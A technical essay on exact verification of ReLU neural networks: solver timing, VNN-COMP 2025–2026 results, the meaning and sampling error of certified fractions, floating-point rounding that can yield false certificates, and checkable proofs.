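Tjeng and colleagues' published times come from Gurobi 7.5.2 on eight 2.2 GHz processors, so part of the gap between their verifier and newer ones is due to older software and hardware. Liao and colleagues ran a full mixed-integer program on the 500-unit network in the first row of the table, using a later version of Gurobi and a 32-core, 4.0 GHz processor. The network was still hard to verify with the newer solver. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, the full program certified 40% of images and took 6,100 seconds on average. Because Tjeng and colleagues had not tested this network, the result does not show how much faster their experiments would run today.

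αβ-CROWN also certified 40%, with a mean of 1,026 seconds. The two means have different limits, so their ratio is misleading. αβ-CROWN left half of the images undecided, and if none of those finished, a limit of 10,000 seconds would raise its mean to about 5,000. On the images it decided, it averaged about 50 seconds, while the full program must have averaged roughly 250 seconds or more. Another exact verifier, nnenum, certified 49% with a mean of 4,995 seconds.

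On small networks, αβ-CROWN still solves the full mixed-integer program formulated by Tjeng and colleagues, using tighter bounds from its own propagation. Other recent tools also combine bound propagation with mixed-integer programming. For example, Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, can pass individual nodes to a mixed-integer solver under certain conditions.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

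VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, runs each tool on rented machines of equal cost. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance (one property of one network), and these limits can total at most six hours per benchmark. Since 2025, tools have earned no extra points for speed, so scores depend only on which instances they solve within the limit. In 2025, αβ-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

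αβ-CROWN won again in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, whose developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that combines a PGD attack with bound propagation and never branches, solved 1,551. Nearly half of the instances therefore need no search at all.

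The next table gives results for some of the benchmarks. Limits marked with an asterisk are averages.

| Benchmark | Network | Instances | Limit (s) | αβ-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 units | 186 | 116 | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP | 128 units | 1,080 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| CORA | 1,750 units | 180 | 30* | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | residual, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 200 | 100 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
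| TinyImageNet | residual, 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 100 | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| VGGNet16 | convolutional, 138 million parameters | 18 | 1,200* | 100% | 88.9% |
| Challenging Certified Training | seven-layer convolutional | 60 | 360* | 63.3% | 55.0% |

Three tools now solve all 186 ACAS Xu instances in under two minutes each. Reluplex, an earlier verifier, took from seconds to days per instance and left some unfinished.

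The much smaller CORA networks are harder for the tools than VGGNet16, the largest network in the table, although their time limit is also much shorter. Some VGGNet16 instances allow only one or a few pixels to change, so few ReLUs can switch between active and inactive.

αβ-CROWN failed to solve 209 instances. Of these, 77 came from a benchmark of vision transformers, which are not plain ReLU networks, and 113 came from CIFAR-100, CORA, TinyImageNet and Challenging Certified Training. These percentages are not certified fractions for the test sets. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, for instance, leave out images that simple bound propagation can verify.

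In the source of the last benchmark, Kaulen trained six networks with recent certified training methods and ran αβ-CROWN on the whole test set of 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, one network reached 83.54% test accuracy and a certified fraction of 66.04%, compared with 61.12% and 45.93% for Xiao and colleagues' penalised network. Training, architecture and verifier all differed, so these figures do not show how much of the gain came from the verifier.

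Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 runs timed out, and those runs took about 832 hours in total. A wider version of the CIFAR-10 network had higher test accuracy (85.37%) than the first network but a lower certified fraction (60.28%), and αβ-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of its images, compared with 6.58% for the first. The true adversarial accuracy is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the first. Because these ranges overlap, it is unclear which network is more robust, even with a current verifier and a limit of more than 16 minutes per image.

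### Do unstable units still set the limit?

None of these methods changes the 2ᵁ worst case, and in the simple model from earlier, each round of splitting still doubles the number of cases. A verifier that processes cases a thousand times as fast can complete only about ten more rounds in the same time. Clip-and-Verify removed up to 96% of the cases, which offsets between four and five rounds.

Liao and colleagues' results fit this model. Raising αβ-CROWN's limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the certified fraction by only 2 to 8 percentage points on the six networks in their table.

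The new methods can still handle many networks with extra unstable units. One benchmark in the 2026 competition included networks to which ReluSplitter had added unstable units. αβ-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, NeuralSAT 90%, PyRAT 78% and Bright 68%. The modified instances had three times the usual time limit, so they may still have taken longer than the originals. Another benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as the proof of NP-completeness does, and four tools solved all 100 instances. The formulas have at most 100 variables, so this is no evidence against verification time growing exponentially on larger ones.

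The number of unstable units now matters less than how many of them the verifier must treat exactly to get a positive bound. For example, the worst-case time of a partial program is exponential only in the number of 0/1 variables it keeps, although keeping fewer gives looser bounds. When Liao and colleagues bounded the third-layer units of the 500-unit network on one MNIST image, going from no 0/1 variables to 23 narrowed the bounds by 38% on average and raised the time from 2.6 to 70 seconds.

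This trade-off is harder for properties that must hold for every possible input rather than only for inputs near one image, because almost all units are then unstable. Liao and colleagues leave such properties to future work.

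## What does a certified fraction establish?

A certified fraction of 91.58% on the 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.1 means that the verifier has produced 9,158 separate proofs. Each proof shows that one network correctly classifies every valid image within 0.1 of one test image. A different network, test image or perturbation set needs a new proof.

### What the proofs leave out

The proofs do not cover changes outside the perturbation set, including many that look small to a person. Moving a white digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change of 1. Halving the brightness lowers a white pixel by 0.5. Both changes are far outside the set at ε = 0.1.

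A much larger ε would include them, but also images that no longer show the digit. At ε = 0.5, a uniform grey image belongs to the perturbation set of every test image. The network assigns the grey image only one class, so it can be robust only on test images of that class, roughly a tenth of MNIST.

Test images also come with labels. For a new input, the correct class is unknown, so the verifier can prove only that the network's answer stays the same throughout the perturbation set. Some papers count such proofs for test inputs too, without requiring the answer to be correct, which can make the certified fraction much larger. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports both figures for networks trained on HIGGS, a two-class dataset. The answer was provably constant for about 82.5% of test inputs, but for one of the networks only 62.7%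 were also classified correctly.

### Sampling error

Most users care about future inputs, for which the test images are only a sample. Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network without further regularisation had 19 certified images out of 100. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range for the underlying share:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.19, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the formula gives a range of 12.5% to 27.8% for the share the verifier would certify, with the same time limit, on a very large number of images from the same source. The formula assumes a random sample, but Xiao and colleagues used the first 100 test images.

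The range for the true adversarial accuracy is much wider, because another 77 images timed out. If all 77 are robust, the total is 96 out of 100, for which the formula gives 90.2% to 98.4%. Allowing for both timeouts and sampling error, the true adversarial accuracy on new images could be from 12.5% to 98.4%. Testing more images would reduce the sampling error but would not show whether the images that timed out are robust.

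With 10,000 images, sampling error is small. The range for a certified fraction of 91.58% is 91.0% to 92.1%.

Sampling error matters less when two verifiers run on the same network and the same images, because only the images on which they disagree count in the comparison. On one network of 800 units, Hybrid MILP certified 71 images out of 100 and refined β-CROWN certified 65. If Hybrid MILP certified the same 65 and six more, a split that lopsided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If instead Hybrid MILP alone certified 15 images and refined β-CROWN alone certified 9, the difference could easily be chance.

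### When are two certified fractions comparable?

Murray certified 95.40% of MNIST test images for one network at ε = 0.3, while Xiao and colleagues certified 80.68% for another, also at ε = 0.3. The first network looks more robust, but the two values of ε measure different things. Murray limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Xiao and colleagues limit the change to each pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing all of them by 0.3 gives a Euclidean length of

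0.3 × √784 = 8.4

This is 28 times Murray's limit. Under that limit, an attacker who changes every pixel equally can change each by only about 0.011. The two percentages therefore do not show which network is more robust.

Even when the perturbation sets match, a reader needs to know:

- the time limit per input, and whether it covers the build stage
- the processors or GPUs, and how many inputs ran at once
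- the versions of the verifier and the solver, and the solver's tolerances
- the value of ε, the way of measuring distance and the scale of the pixel values
- the number of test inputs and how the researchers chose them
- the number of timeouts, memory failures and other errors, and how the mean time counts them
- whether inputs that the network misclassifies can count as certified

Omitting one item can mislead readers even when the others are reported. Xiao and colleagues compare the 19% with 89.13% for a regularised network and state both time limits in the text of their paper, but they mention only in a table caption that the 19% comes from 100 images.

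### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

The proof that the mixed-integer encoding is correct assumes exact real numbers. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

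comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right and 1 if it subtracts first. Sums inside a trained network rarely involve such extreme numbers, but each may have hundreds of terms, and the result depends slightly on their order. Software libraries and processors use different orders, so a deployed network may not give exactly the same scores as the copy that its developers verified.

The verifier rounds too. Gurobi works in double precision, which keeps more digits than single precision, and it treats a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below a small tolerance. If rounding turns a slightly negative bound on the margin into a slightly positive one, the solver may discard a node that contains a counterexample. Severe rounding errors can also make a run fail. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) mentions an earlier report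 that MIPVerify returned invalid numbers on pruned networks.

### How much does this affect ordinary networks?

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify on networks with Xiao and colleagues' small architecture, trained adversarially with the stability penalty. The certified fractions were 94.63% on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 44.73% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They took 32 certified test images from each dataset and altered them to lie very close to the point where the network stops being robust. MIPVerify still certified the altered images. Jia and Rinard then looked for counterexamples under five common ways of computing the network's convolutions.

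Jia and Rinard found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. One fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. MIPVerify's certificates can therefore be wrong for ordinarily trained networks. But they chose the altered images to be as fragile as possible, so this rate does not estimate how often certificates for unaltered test images are wrong.

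Murray did search for false certificates among unaltered test images, using a different kind of certifier. It computes a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the margin can change with distance, and certifies an input if

margin at the input > Lipschitz constant × ε

Murray tested three ordinarily trained networks, one each for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the usual values of ε, a search for counterexamples found none for any certified test image. False certificates existed for specially chosen inputs, but only at ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

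This is reassuring but doesn't settle the question for MIPVerify. Murray's search could have missed counterexamples, and a Lipschitz certifier usually underestimates robustness, which gives it some slack to absorb rounding errors. An exact verifier has no such slack because it certifies an input however small its lowest margin is. Jia and Rinard saw this difference when they ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on their MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals and none of the altered versions.

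Still, rounding should rarely matter for unaltered images. The largest margin that Jia and Rinard's search overcame was 0.00032, and few test images are likely to have a lowest margin that close to zero. Rounding therefore probably affects an ordinary network's certified fraction far less than timeouts do, although neither experiment measured this effect for an exact verifier.

### Networks built to mislead a verifier

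The risk is much greater when the network's supplier wants it to pass verification. In 2025, MIPVerify certified 97% robust accuracy for specially built networks whose actual robust accuracy was lower. Murray also modified the three networks above to make rounding errors larger, which lowered test accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the modified networks, the search refuted certificates for unaltered test images at the usual ε. It refuted 24 on MNIST, 204 on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of those certified. The true counts may be higher because the search was incomplete.

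A certified fraction is therefore weak evidence about a network from an untrusted source unless the verifier accounts for rounding.

Programming errors can also produce false certificates, regardless of who trained the network. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers for such errors using networks with known counterexamples that attacks struggle to find. It exposed bugs in αβ-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 verification competition included a benchmark of this kind. Every instance in it has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug.

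### Margins and outward rounding

An easy precaution is to leave an allowance for error. A user might verify at ε = 0.1 but claim robustness only at 0.09999, or require the lowest margin to exceed some small positive number. This barely increases running time, but Jia and Rinard point out that it guarantees nothing unless the allowance is larger than the worst possible rounding error. The network's builder can also rescale its scores, which makes any fixed allowance meaningless.

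With outward rounding, the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its own rounding errors cannot push the true value outside the bounds. The bounds cover the deployed network only if they also account for rounding errors in the software that runs it, and changing that software can invalidate them.

Murray instead proves a limit on how far rounding can shift the margin anywhere in the perturbation set, and adds that limit to the right-hand side of the Lipschitz test. GPUPoly, an incomplete verifier that runs on GPUs, accounts for rounding errors at each step of computing its bounds. The table shows how much each approach lowers the certified fraction when the network runs in single precision.

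| Network | Murray, no rounding | Murray, with rounding | GPUPoly, no rounding | GPUPoly, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 41.26% | 0.02% |

GPUPoly used a smaller perturbation set contained in Murray's, so the useful comparison is between each tool's two columns. Extra measurements made before deployment raised Murray's CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. Neither tool lost any certificates in double precision, so running the network that way would avoid the loss where the slower arithmetic is acceptable.

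Murray's method takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a calculation of 5 to 20 seconds for each of these networks. But it is not an exact verifier, and the tests cover only fully connected networks. Software has checked the proofs behind the method, but not the program that ran the tests.

Exact methods that account for rounding are much more limited. According to Murray, FMIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming, has been tried only on images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. Another approach translates the network into ordinary program code and checks it with general software verifiers. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the tool with the most correct answers got 375 of 912 problems right, but it also gave 69 wrong answers. With standard settings, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and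 no wrong ones, but it ran out of time on 539 problems and out of memory on the other 211.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write out its proof of robustness so that a much simpler program can check it. The proof needs the search tree and, for each case at the end of a branch, evidence that the case contains no counterexample. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the evidence for each case as a list of multipliers for the constraints.

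The two-unit network from earlier shows what they do. Its margin is 0.25 + y₁ − y₂, and a counterexample needs a margin of zero or less. When the second unit is off, y₂ = 0, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

0.25 + y₁ ≤ 0 and −y₁ ≤ 0

Adding these gives 0.25 ≤ 0, which is false. When the second unit is on, y₂ = x − 0.2, and the constraints include

0.45 + y₁ − x ≤ 0 and x − y₁ ≤ 0

Their sum is 0.45 ≤ 0, which is also false. The multipliers here are all 1, but in general they can be any non-negative numbers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

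Once a solver has found the multipliers, checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes storing them as fractions and checking them in exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding and the need to trust the solver. The same method can certify the bounds on each unit, which must hold for the encoding to be valid. An infeasible case never needs more non-zero multipliers than the number of variables plus one.

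*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one case grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions, but it makes no claims about performance on real networks. The number of cases can be the larger problem. One MNIST image in Tjeng and colleagues' tests needed 103,481 nodes, and if each split creates two cases, a proof of that size has about 50,000 cases to check. Any cuts the solver used would also need evidence.

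Marabou can already produce such proofs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic and that a checker with exact arithmetic is slower. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a formally verified checker for Marabou's proofs, the first for any neural network verifier.

Even a perfect checker confirms only how the network behaves in exact arithmetic. The certifier that Murray tested was formally verified and computed with exact fractions, yet rounding in the networks still produced false certificates. Jia and Rinard suggest removing this mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic by restricting weights and unit outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large compared with any rounding error, the software can round each result back to the exact value, and the order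 of addition no longer matters. The network must then be trained and verified in this restricted form. When Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers had studied such networks much less than ordinary ones.
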